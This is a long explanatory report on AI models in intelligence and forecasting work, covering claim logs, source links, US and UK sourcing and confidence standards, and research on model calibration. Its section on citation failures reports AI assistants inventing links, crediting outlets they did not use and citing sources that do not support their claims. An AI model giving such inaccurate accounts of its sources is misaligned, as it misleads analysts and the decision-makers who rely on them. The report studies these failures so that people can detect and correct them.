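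A service can run its own trial with little extra work. For each question, analysts record a probability, see the model's forecast and then record a revised probability. After a few hundred questions have resolved, the service can compare the Brier scores of the analysts' first forecasts, the model's forecasts, the simple averages of the two and the revised forecasts. If the revised forecasts score no better than the averages, the analysts' time spent revising is wasted.

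### Where a model's forecast can stand

A model's forecast can be the default on short-term questions that come up often and rest on public evidence, provided the service has scored the model on at least a few hundred of them. Tanker traffic, oil prices and election results are good candidates. Analysts can overrule the default but should record their reason and their own numerical forecast, so that the service can later check whether overruling made the forecasts more accurate.

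Low cost makes model forecasts attractive. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars for ten minutes' work. A team can therefore ask a hundred related questions and see which developments would change the answer. Governments have begun to buy such services. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic has worked for the British government, but doesn't specify what the work was.

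When secret reporting or deception matters, the model's forecast should be only one input. Suppose a model that has read only public sources gives a closure a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. The service also has a secret report, which the analyst judges would be three times as likely to appear if the state were planning a closure as if it were not. The odds rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. This result depends on the analyst's figure of three, which reflects how the source got the information and whether the state wanted the service to hear it. If the public articles and the secret report come from the same official, the analyst has to use a smaller figure.

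No record of scored forecasts supports using a model's probability as the default for questions about a leader's intentions or an unprecedented crisis, so the analyst should treat it as a suggestion to challenge. The minister decides what to do with any probability. In the rerouting example, the 4 per cent threshold came from the costs of rerouting and closure, and would be lower if the minister also counted the danger to the crews.

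## Why link every claim to its source and log what the model wrote?

An analyst can discover that a press article and a secret report come from the same official only if the file shows the origin of each. Source links and claim logs make this possible. A source link points from one claim to the exact passage that supports it, so a reader can check the claim. A claim log records each claim a model generates, how the model produced it, who checked it and what happened to it. The team can use the log to find the affected claims months later, when a source turns out to be unreliable or a model turns out to have misread every date in a certain format.

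### Four ways a citation can fail

Suppose a model writes that the neighbouring state's tankers will leave the strait by 14 May, and cites a source. In the simplest failure, the source does not exist, and the model has made up a plausible web address or report number. Software can catch most made-up sources by opening the address or looking up the number.

A source can also exist but not support the claim. The cited report may concern a different port, or mention only that the tanker company was considering a move. The link opens normally, so somebody has to read the passage to notice the problem.

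Sometimes a source supports the claim but only repeats another source. For example, a shipping newsletter reports the departure because a news agency did, and the agency heard it from one manager at the tanker company. Each citation is accurate, but an analyst would be wrong to count the newsletter, the agency and the manager as three independent sources.

Finally, a model may have written the source, such as a web article assembled from the newsletter or one of the service's own summaries that someone saved in the document store last month. Such texts read like any others and may cite genuine reports. They also make it harder to trace an error to its origin. If last month's summary changed "may have ordered" to "has ordered", a model that uses the summary this month will repeat the error, even though its citation accurately reflects the summary.

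### How often citations fail

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is one of the largest public tests. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real audiences, and each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing and context, and on whether they separated opinion from fact or added opinions that the cited source did not contain.

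They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent. The sourcing figure depends heavily on one assistant:

| Assistant | Answers with significant sourcing problems | Answers with any significant problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |

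The sourcing rate would be about 18 per cent without Gemini. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 per cent of its answers. It made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify in 54 per cent, such as crediting CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, while linking only to other organisations. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4 per cent of its answers.

The EBU and BBC give no separate rate for invented links, because their sourcing rating combines several kinds of failure. But they found invented links in answers from Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT, including some to the broadcasters' own websites. Norway's NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed an article. A similar mistake could be more serious in intelligence work. An analyst who follows an invented link to a notice on the neighbouring navy's website and finds nothing might decide that the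 navy has deleted the notice, and treat the deletion as a sign of preparation.

When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, many of the figures in ChatGPT's answer appeared in neither of its sources. Finland's Yle called such references "ceremonial citations" because they make an answer look well researched without supporting it. When NRK asked about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity gave 19 links but referred to only three of them.

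The journalists also found sources that repeated other sources. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed one claim to a Wikipedia page. That page attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article. Of the 108 sources Radio-Canada counted in ChatGPT's answers, 58 per cent were Wikipedia pages. The study does not give a rate for repeated sources or for sources written by a model. Both are harder to measure because the rater has to trace every source to its origin.

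The broadcasters were not neutral judges, because they were assessing how AI companies' products treated their own work, and one of them, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI. The study also suggests that their request for a particular outlet's material may have caused some of Gemini's false attributions. The assistants tested are now more than a year old. Among the answers the BBC assessed, the share with a significant problem had already fallen from 51 per cent in its first round, published in February 2025, to 37 per cent in this one.

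It is unclear how much further the assistants have improved. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU's members want to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026 the EBU was still quoting the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). A Polish readership research body presented its own replication in January 2026, and the results were similar, according to Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026).

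An intelligence team's model would usually answer from stored documents instead of the open web. This prevents most invented sources, because software can reject any citation that does not match a stored document, but it does much less to prevent unsupported claims. Decostanzi and colleagues' humanitarian reporting system also worked from a fixed collection, yet nearly a quarter of its claims lacked full support.

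### What a usable link needs

A link should lead to the exact passage and show the sentences on either side, which often qualify it. If the link leads only to a forty-page report, a busy analyst may not look for the right sentence. The Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne found AI assistants citing a website's front page, where a reader has almost no chance of finding the claim. For a translated source, the link should also show the original wording, because the translation may contain the error.

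The team also needs a stored copy of each web page, because pages change and an opponent can edit one after analysts have relied on it. When the software saves a page, it can calculate a hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file. An analyst can then check the hash to confirm that the copy is the one the model read.

Each copy needs three dates: when the event happened, when the source reported it and when the team saved it. An article published this week may describe an order from last year, and a model given only the publication date could put the order in the wrong place on the timeline.

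The link should also identify the original source. For the newsletter, that means tracing the claim back through the news agency to the manager at the tanker company. Tracing is usually the slowest part, and it may end at a paywall or a phrase like "officials said". An entry of "origin unknown" is still useful, because analysts then know not to count the item as independent evidence.

A claim that something did not happen should link to a record of the search behind it, because no passage can show, for example, that nobody has reported sea mines near the strait. The record should give the search terms, the date and the collection searched, so that a reader can judge how much an empty result means. When Georgia's public broadcaster asked Perplexity about the Musk salute, Perplexity found nothing on the subject in the broadcaster's reporting and concluded that, according to the broadcaster,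 Musk had not given the salute.

Source links help only if people open them. In a Reuters Institute survey of 27 markets, 4 per cent of respondents said they always or often clicked from AI chatbots to original sources, compared with 19 per cent for search engines, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. The 4 per cent figure includes people who do not use chatbots for news, so the rate among users is probably higher. Analysts also have more reason to check than news readers do. A team can make checking more likely by linking each claim to only the one or two passages that best support it.

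### What US standards require

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206, 2015) requires an endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific part of the analysis, such as a judgement, alternative hypothesis or confidence level, depends on one. The endnote must give the source's producer, title, date, classification, any page number, and an identifier that lets an authorised reader find it. The text or the endnote must also describe what affects the source's quality, such as its access, motives or the possibility that someone is using it to deceive.

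The directive tells analysts to cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form, and encourages them to summarise the sources as a group, including which ones corroborate or contradict one another. Both practices help when several reports repeat the same source. The directive does less to prevent unsupported claims, because it asks for at most a page number rather than the exact passage.

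The agency must keep a record of sources that may change or disappear, such as internet posts or chat transcripts, for at least a year. If an assessment covers a stated period, the agency keeps the source information for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. This is reasonable for the strait, but a foresight unit that copied the rule for a study of 2050 could lose its evidence nearly two decades before anyone could check the study against events.

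ICD 206 does not mention AI, but ICS 206-01, which ODNI signed on 2 December 2024, does. The newer standard covers public and commercial information and the intelligence analysts produce from it. Federal News Network reports that it replaced a 2017 standard that was not public. According to Pangea Research, analysts must now cite an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to evaluate what it contributed. Ervin Zubic's *ICS 206–01* lists the details as the tool's name, its performance (such as precision and recall), the origin of its training data, and the model's version and relevant settings. When a data company is not the original source, the citation should also identify who created the data, where it is hosted and any changes made to it.

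*Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post by the software vendor Babel Street, reproduces the standard's example of how to describe a generative AI source. The example names the platform and quotes the prompt, which asks for a report on Beijing and ends "Include citations from National Geographic." When the broadcasters made a similar request, Gemini often named the outlet without linking to it. An analyst could therefore follow the example and still leave the reader unable to check any claim in the report.

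Pangea Research explains that the standard treats AI tools as sources, and compares a model's training data to a human source's access. The comparison is misleading when a model summarises documents, because the model has no access to the strait and adds no evidence to the reports. If an endnote lists the model beside those reports, a hurried reader may count it as one more source. The citation should make clear that the documents are the evidence and that the model only processed them.

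The standard concerns public and commercial information, so it may not apply to a model that summarises a case officer's reports. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Jason Barrett, who leads open-source work for the US agencies, described the standard as a foundation and the first of several updates. ICD 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets out traceability and audit duties for AI systems in general.

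Debora Pfaff wants agencies to separate AI's contributions from people's and to describe the prompts they used. She also proposes audit logs and reviews of cases in which AI-derived judgements led to mistakes. The minister would learn from disclosure alone that a model took part, but not which sentences it affected or whether an analyst later rewrote any of them. A claim log can record these details, so the assessment needs only a short note.

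### One claim through the log

Suppose a case officer reports a conversation with a manager at the state tanker company. A model reads the report and extracts a claim for the file on the strait. Six weeks later, the invented record looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as the model wrote it | The shipping ministry has ordered the state's tankers to leave the strait by 14 May. |
| Passage | "The manager said the tankers have orders to be out of the strait by the 14th." Report 231, paragraph 6 |
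| Stored copy | Report of 9 May, saved the same day, with its hash |
| Original source | Manager at the state tanker company (source number 58) |
| Model and version | Name, version and settings |
| Prompt | Extraction prompt 12, with all the text the model received |
| Time | 10 May, 07:42 |
| Reviewer | Naval analyst, 10 May, 09:15 |
| Decision | Amended to "A manager at the state tanker company said its tankers have orders to leave the strait by 14 May." The passage does not say who gave the orders. |
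| Used in | Weekly digest of 11 May; assessment of 12 May, second key judgement |
| Later correction | 21 June: the manager told the case officer that he had read about the orders in a shipping newsletter. The claim no longer counts as an insider's account. |

The software has to fill in every log field down to the time when the model runs, because nobody could reliably reconstruct the model version or the prompt six months later. The prompt field has to include the instructions and every passage the model received, because the analyst's question is only part of what shaped the answer.

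The log keeps the model's sentence even though the analyst rejected it. If she had typed over the mention of the shipping ministry, nobody could later count it as an error. The correction of 21 June is also a new entry and doesn't overwrite the decision of 10 May. If the minister asks in July why the May assessment was so confident, the team can show what it knew at the time.

Even after the correction, the tankers may well have had orders. But the service thought it had an insider's account, and it now has only a newsletter in which an opponent could have planted the story.

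### Finding everything that relied on a bad source

Once the manager's account loses its value, the team has to find everything that used it. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020) already requires something similar of US agencies. When one revises or recalls a product, the others must be able to identify quickly which of their own products repeat it or are based on it, and must promptly notify the people who received them. ODNI's *Revision Recall* defines a machine-readable format for the notices, including the reason and any action the recipient has to take.

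This policy tracks whole products, so an analyst who learns that another agency has recalled a report still has to work out which sentences of a later assessment depended on it. With a claim log, a search for source number 58 returns every claim based on the manager and every product that used one of those claims, even where an analyst paraphrased it. Here, it would find the second key judgement of 12 May.

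The same search works when a model turns out to be faulty. Suppose the team discovers that the version it used from 3 to 19 June misread phrases like "next Tuesday". The team searches the log for that version and finds 2,000 extracted dates, 40 of which were used in an assessment. Analysts can correct those 40 the same day while a repaired model extracts the rest again. If the log did not record the version, the team might have to recheck every date in the file.

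### Measuring errors in everyday work

A log also lets the team measure the model's error rate on the team's own material. If reviewers check 5,000 claims in a month and correct 150, the measured rate is 3 per cent. This rate includes only the errors they noticed, so a reviewer who accepted every claim unread would record a rate of zero.

To estimate how many errors the reviewers missed, a second analyst rechecks a random sample of 400 of the 4,850 accepted claims and finds that 8, or 2 per cent, are wrong. This suggests that about 97 of the accepted claims are wrong. If the 150 corrections were all justified, the model made about 247 errors, a rate of almost 5 per cent, and the reviewers caught 61 per cent of them, which is the value of d in the expected-cost rule.

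The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 44 to 75 per cent. The estimate will improve as the team adds samples each month. Because every record includes the prompt, the model and the source, the team can also compare error rates across languages or check whether a new version of the model makes more mistakes with dates.

### Keeping a model's claim from returning as evidence

Suppose an analyst asks in late June how well supported the tanker order is. The document store returns six items: the case officer's report, three summaries by the service's own model, the weekly digest and a note from an allied service. The log shows that the summaries and the digest all rest on the case officer's report, which now leads back to the newsletter. The allied note may be based on the digest, which the service shared in May, so the service has to ask its ally where the information came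 from.

To prevent such loops, the team should permanently label everything a model writes and set its search tool to return the source passages instead of the model's summary. The label can still get lost if, for example, an analyst copies a sentence into an email and a colleague saves the email as a new document. Software can compare new documents with logged claims and flag close copies, but it may miss a thoroughly reworded sentence.

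Foresight teams have a similar problem with weak signals. Five newsletters about a crewless ship may look like a growing trend when all five have copied one press release. A foresight unit hardly needs a log as detailed as an intelligence service's, but recording the original source of each signal would prevent this mistake.

### A record instead of a report

Practitioners writing in The Cipher Brief propose giving customers a searchable log of judgements instead of a finished report. Each judgement would appear with its source, the system action that surfaced it and the analysts' decisions about it. Customers could look up the latest judgements at any time. The service would preserve each judgement as the analyst originally made it and score it once the outcome was known, for example with a Brier score. If a judgement proved wrong, a reviewer could trace the failure to a particular source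 rating or assumption.

The writers build systems of this kind, so they have a stake in the idea. They claim that it makes accuracy measurable for the first time in history, though not that it makes analysts more accurate. The claim to be first goes too far, since forecasting tournaments have scored people for years using little more than dated lists of probabilities.

A log would also be a poor replacement for a finished assessment. The defence minister may have ten minutes to read and needs conclusions that somebody has committed to. If the judgements change continuously, the defence and foreign ministers could read them on different days and arrive at the same meeting with different answers. A service can get most of the benefit of a log by attaching it to a dated assessment, so that a sceptical reader can trace a key judgement to its source passages.

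### Cost and volume

Keeping such a record takes time, but software can do most of the recording. Suppose a model produces 20,000 claims a month, 400 of which reach an assessment. At a minute per claim, people would need 333 hours to record their decisions on all of them, but less than seven to do so for the 400. Nobody knows in advance which claims will matter, so the software can record its own fields for all 20,000, and people can add theirs when a claim enters a draft. At five kilobytes a record, a month's claims would take up only about 100 megabytes.

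ICS 206-01 similarly calls for full sourcing in finished assessments, less in a daily media summary, and only good metadata in internal research files, according to Pangea Research. In a crisis, ICD 206 also allows an agency to send out an assessment first and reissue it with complete sourcing within 30 days. A team could give reviewers the same 30 days to complete their log entries, but the software must fill in its fields immediately.

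The team couldn't read 20,000 records a month, but it doesn't need to, because it mostly searches them when something goes wrong. The greater risk is that reviewers start accepting claims out of habit, making the logged approvals meaningless. The monthly recheck of accepted claims would reveal this.

### Protecting the log

The most serious objection to keeping a claim log is that an opponent could steal it. The log would show them what the service is asking, which sources support its judgements and what kinds of text its model misreads, and they could use this to plant false reports. A service cannot remove this risk entirely, but it can reduce it by keeping the names behind source numbers in a separate system, restricting each analyst to the records needed for a task, and recording who searches the log.

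ICD 206 already addresses part of this problem for endnotes. An agency may leave out details that would raise the classification of the text, as long as an authorised reader can still find the source. The agency removes all sourcing before it releases an assessment to the public.

A log should also prevent anyone from quietly changing old entries, but sometimes the service has to delete material. For example, ODNI's recall policy requires agencies to remove a product recalled to comply with US surveillance law. The service should then delete the claim and the passage from the log but keep the claim's number and the list of products that used it, so that it can find the assessments it has to correct.

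### When the model explains itself

The reasons a model gives for an answer when asked may not be what produced it, as the practitioners in The Cipher Brief warn, so a log that depended on them would be of little use. The most useful fields in the tanker record do not depend on them. An analyst can check whether the passage says who gave the orders without relying on the model's explanation. The team can keep that explanation if it labels it as more model output.

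Because the log holds the prompt, the passages and the model version, an analyst can also test what influenced an answer by removing a piece of evidence and asking again. Answers may vary by chance, so the analyst should run the model several times with the manager's report and several times without it. Comparing the answers shows whether the report made a difference, but not why. The test works only while the service still offers that version of the model, so the analyst should test important judgements before the assessment goes out.

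## Why is a model's confidence different from confidence in the evidence?

Many AI tools print a percentage beside each claim. A "98%" next to "The navy has moved sea mines to its northern base" may mean only that the model has very likely read a newspaper article correctly, but a minister who sees it will probably conclude that the mines are almost certainly there.

A number like this could be any of three quantities. Likelihood is the probability that something has happened or will happen. Evidence confidence is how well the sources and reasoning support that probability. Model confidence is how sure a model is, or reports being, that its output is right. The model could be right to be 98 per cent sure that it has read the article correctly. But if the article cites one anonymous dockworker, an analyst might put the chance that the mines are at the base at only 30 per cent, and have little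 confidence in that estimate.

### The US and British scales

ODNI's ICD 203 gives analysts two sets of terms for likelihood and ties each term to a range of probabilities. British analysts use a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
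| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40 to below 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
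| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95 to below 100% |

The US ranges share their endpoints, so an analyst can call a 20 per cent chance either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British ranges have gaps between them, and no term covers exactly 50 per cent. The scales differ most just below the middle, where a 43 per cent chance is "unlikely" in a US assessment but a "realistic possibility" in a British one. A model that summarises an ally's report therefore has to keep track of which scale each term comes from.

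ICD 203 bans putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so an analyst cannot write "We have high confidence that a closure is unlikely". The analyst could instead write, "A closure in the next six months is unlikely. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because it relies on one source inside the naval ministry." The rule concerns the analyst's confidence and does not mention a model's. But a percentage from a model could cause the same confusion, so a service would be wise to keep it out of the sentence that gives the likelihood too.

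### What agencies mean by confidence

According to ICD 203, an analyst's confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. A National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI released in 2024, reports that most agencies agreed on three levels of confidence, high, moderate and low, but that agencies disagreed on the criteria. All gave the most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how difficult the question was and whether someone might be trying to deceive the analyst. Two agencies could therefore read the same reports about the strait and give the same judgement different confidence levels.

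The paper traces the problem back to the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which used confidence levels without explaining them. Senior customers' later questions showed that they were confused when a sentence gave both a likelihood and a confidence level. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance to separate the two, and ICD 203 adopted this in 2015. The paper found that the confusion continued and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". It presents four options for readers to consider: agencies could improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing. The paper's information dates from April 2019, so agencies may have changed their guidance since.

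Likelihood and confidence in the evidence are different, but weak evidence should leave a probability close to where it would be without that evidence. The paper calls it nonsensical for an analyst to write that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade Freedonia tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgement, because weak evidence cannot justify such a strong claim. But an analyst with hardly any reporting could reasonably call an invasion tomorrow very unlikely, since countries seldom invade each other on any given day.

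The UK government defines confidence more fully, as the soundness and stability of the foundations of an assessment. Analysts rate it high, moderate or low using a tool that covers the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They add a statement that identifies the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, explains how to reduce it. A British analyst might therefore lower a rating because events are moving quickly, even if the sources are excellent. An American reader who assumes the rating describes the sources could misunderstand it.

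### Where a model's confidence comes from

Software can measure a model's confidence by reading the probabilities the model calculates as it writes. If a question has four possible answers, A to D, and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "B" as the next word, the software records 90 per cent confidence in B. For a longer answer, the software can ask the model whether the answer is true and read the probability it assigns to the word "true".

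Many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities. The probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons before it answers, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Once the model has written that the answer should be C, the probability of "C" as its final answer will be high whether or not the reasoning was sound.

A team can also ask any model for a percentage, but the answer is just more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they express it. Michael and colleagues found that models copy the human habit of favouring round numbers. On one of their tests, 91 per cent of the percentages from models without extended reasoning were multiples of five.

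The percentage a model states may also differ from its internal estimate of accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads this estimate and adjusts the stated confidence to match it, which greatly reduced calibration error. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so a service could try it on an open model that it runs on its own network.

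The third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If nine of ten runs give 14 May as the tankers' departure date, the model's confidence is 90 per cent. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and the software has to treat "14 May" and "the 14th" as the same answer. If the model misreads "next Thursday" the same way in every run, its confidence in the wrong date will be 100 per cent.

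With all three methods, the meaning of the number depends on the question. If an analyst asks whether an article reports that the mines have moved, the number reflects confidence in the model's reading of the article, but if the analyst asks whether the mines have moved, it estimates how likely it is that they have. A tool that displays only a percentage does not show which question produced it.

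### How researchers measure calibration

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. To test this, researchers group a model's answers by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is the expected calibration error.

Suppose a model extracts 100 dates. It gives 60 of them 95 per cent confidence, and 54 of those, or 90 per cent, are right. It gives the other 40 dates 70 per cent confidence, and 30 of those, or 75 per cent, are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 5 percentage points in both groups, so the expected calibration error is 5 points. But the model's average confidence is 85 per cent and its overall accuracy is 84 per cent, so a team that compared only these averages would think the model was almost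 perfectly calibrated.

Good calibration alone does not make confidence useful. If the same model had given all 100 dates 84 per cent confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but the analyst could not tell which dates to check first.

### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88 per cent confident in their answers and right 79 per cent of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from law-school entrance exams, which were hard for them, and underconfident on science trivia, which was easy for them. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people.

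One of the tests varied the difficulty without changing the type of question. A model received a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at which that person would die, and gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. The researchers calculated the true probability from US government life tables. The models' confidence rose as the allowed error grew, but not by enough. When the guess had to be within one year, their average confidence was 34.2 per cent, but the true probability was 9.6 per cent. When it could be up to 20 years off, their average confidence was 80.5 per cent and the true probability was 92 per cent.

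Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average calibration error of 3.7 points on this test, compared with 15 for the other models. Some models may have been trained on the life tables, so their calibration could be worse on unfamiliar subjects.

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) shows how overconfident models can look on very hard questions. It compares their stated confidence with their accuracy on 2,500 academic questions, giving extra weight to large gaps. In August 2025, the errors on this measure ranged from 34 to 89 points. An online encyclopedia article, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives May 2026 figures that it attributes to Scale AI: 38 for GPT-5.4 Pro, 47 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If these second-hand figures are right, the leading models of spring 2026 were still badly overconfident on this exam.

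But the way the organisers chose the questions makes overconfidence look worse. They considered only questions that several leading models had failed to answer reliably. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 80 per cent confident in each of ten answers and gets eight right. If an examiner keeps only the two questions it got wrong, the model will appear to be 80 per cent confident and always wrong. The distortion is greatest for the models used to select the questions, and it affects newer models to the extent that they make the same mistakes.

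ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 new multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question, scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options with 25 per cent confidence each time.

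That does not prove that all five were badly calibrated, because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that gets 70 per cent of the answers right and always states 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.21. A perfectly calibrated model's expected score is never above 0.25, though, so the 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite indicates poor calibration. It was one of the newer models in the test, so a team cannot assume that an update will improve calibration. Developers have since released newer models than any of the 15 tested.

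Some of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The stronger models usually gave 25 per cent confidence, which is reasonable for a guess among four options, and they were right more often than that. This is encouraging, but the kiosk question is obviously unanswerable, whereas for questions about a foreign leader's intentions there are usually plenty of articles that seem to contain the answer.

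### How training affects confidence

Training a model to follow instructions can make it both more accurate and worse calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after this training. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but calibration error rose by 13.1 points. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 2.7 points.

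The models were also more confident in an answer when the researchers presented it as the model's own. When the researchers attributed the same answer to the user, average confidence fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on how they measured it, and calibration improved. A team that wants a model to assess a claim the model has extracted should therefore present the claim as somebody else's.

The confidence that a small model states may provide no useful information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that instruction-trained models with three to nine billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time when simply asked for a percentage. This could affect an intelligence service that uses small models because they are easier to run on a protected network.

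Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and receives a reward for the correct ones. If the reward depends only on correctness, the model gets no reward for expressing doubt. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this kind of training raised one small model's average confidence from about 88 per cent to over 98 per cent, including on wrong answers.

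Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to include a Brier score. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, and the training then subtracts the Brier score. A wrong answer given with 90 per cent confidence loses 0.81 points, while one given with 20 per cent confidence loses only 0.04. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse and their method improved it.

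These results seem to conflict with Michael and colleagues' finding that the reasoning models they tested were well calibrated, since developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train such models. But they compared different products, not one model before and after training, so other differences between the products could explain the finding. A buyer cannot infer a model's calibration from how it was trained and has to measure it.

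### Ten reports or one

Even a perfectly calibrated model can badly mislead a reader about the evidence. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent probability (odds of 1 to 4) that the navy has moved sea mines to its northern base. Ten articles then report the move, each three times as likely to appear if the mines are there as if they are not.

If ten reporters found out independently, each article multiplies the odds by three. Together they multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the move becomes practically certain. If nine of the articles copied the first, the analyst should multiply the odds by three only once, which makes them 3 to 4, a probability of 43 per cent.

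| Independent origins | Odds that the mines are there | Probability | US term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% | Unlikely |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% | Likely |
| 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% | Very likely |
| 10 | 59,049 to 4 | 99.99% | Almost certain |

This assumes that the nine outlets would have copied the story whether or not it was true. If one of the editors phoned the port before publishing, that outlet's article adds some independent evidence.

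Now suppose the analyst asks a model what the articles report. The model answers, with 99 per cent confidence, that all ten report the move. That confidence is justified, because anyone who reads the articles can confirm the answer. But it could be just as high whether the articles had ten origins or one, so the analyst cannot use it to decide whether the probability should be 43 per cent or 99.99 per cent.

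Setting a minimum confidence level for the model would not help. McMahon recommends that intelligence tools follow US government standards for explainable AI, which include a rule that a system should operate only when it "reaches sufficient confidence in its output". This rule could stop a model from guessing at a blurred date, but here the model would easily meet it.

The analyst often does not know whether the articles are independent. Suppose that after reading them, the analyst thinks they are equally likely to have ten origins or one. The probability that the mines are there is then halfway between 43 and 99.99 per cent, or about 71 per cent, which both scales call "likely". The analyst should have low confidence in that estimate, because tracing the articles to their origin would move it sharply up or down. A 71 per cent estimate based on thirty years of shipping statistics might hardly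 change with another month of data. Because the likelihood is the same in both cases, the minister would need a separate statement about the evidence to see the difference.

### What to show beside a finished claim

Suppose the team establishes that the ten articles all repeat one news agency's story. The assessment can then state the likelihood in its own sentence: "It is unlikely that the navy has moved sea mines to its northern base." Beside it, the team can show two fields:

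| Extraction reliability | Evidence confidence |
|---|---|
| **High.** All ten articles report the move. Analysts found errors in 2 per cent of 400 similar extractions last month. | **Low.** All ten articles repeat one agency story, which cites an unnamed dockworker. Satellite images of the base could settle the question. |

A reader can see that the service needs another source and that nobody needs to reread the articles. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried something similar in 1976, according to the National Intelligence University paper, using percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for confidence in the source material. It later discontinued the experiment.

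The extraction field should show how often the model has been right on similar material, not the confidence it states. If the model states 95 per cent confidence in claims that are right only 88 per cent of the time, the field should show 88 per cent. The team has to repeat the measurement when its sources change, because *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* notes that models become worse at assessing themselves on unfamiliar material.

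Combining the two fields into one score would be misleading. Suppose the team converts low evidence confidence to 0.3 and averages it with an extraction reliability of 0.98. The result is 0.64, which is too high for a claim that rests on one dockworker's story. A more accurate model would raise the score further, even without new evidence about the base.

Multiplying the two gives 0.29. But a claim from a badly scanned page, with an extraction reliability of 0.49 and an evidence score of 0.6, also gets 0.29. The team could improve that claim in a minute by having someone read the page, whereas the claim about the mines needs new evidence. The team can't tell from the combined score which of these a claim needs.

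Multiplication also looks like a rule of probability, but the evidence score is a rating and not a probability. Even with real probabilities, the product would be too low. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the model read an article correctly, and that the article would then justify a 43 per cent probability that the mines are at the base. The product is 26 per cent. But if the model misread the article, the mines could still be there, and the analyst would return to the original 20 per cent. The probability is therefore

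(0.6 × 0.43) + (0.4 × 0.20) ≈ 0.34

The analyst can allow for a possible misreading in this way when estimating the likelihood, and still show the two fields separately.

### Could a model rate the evidence itself?

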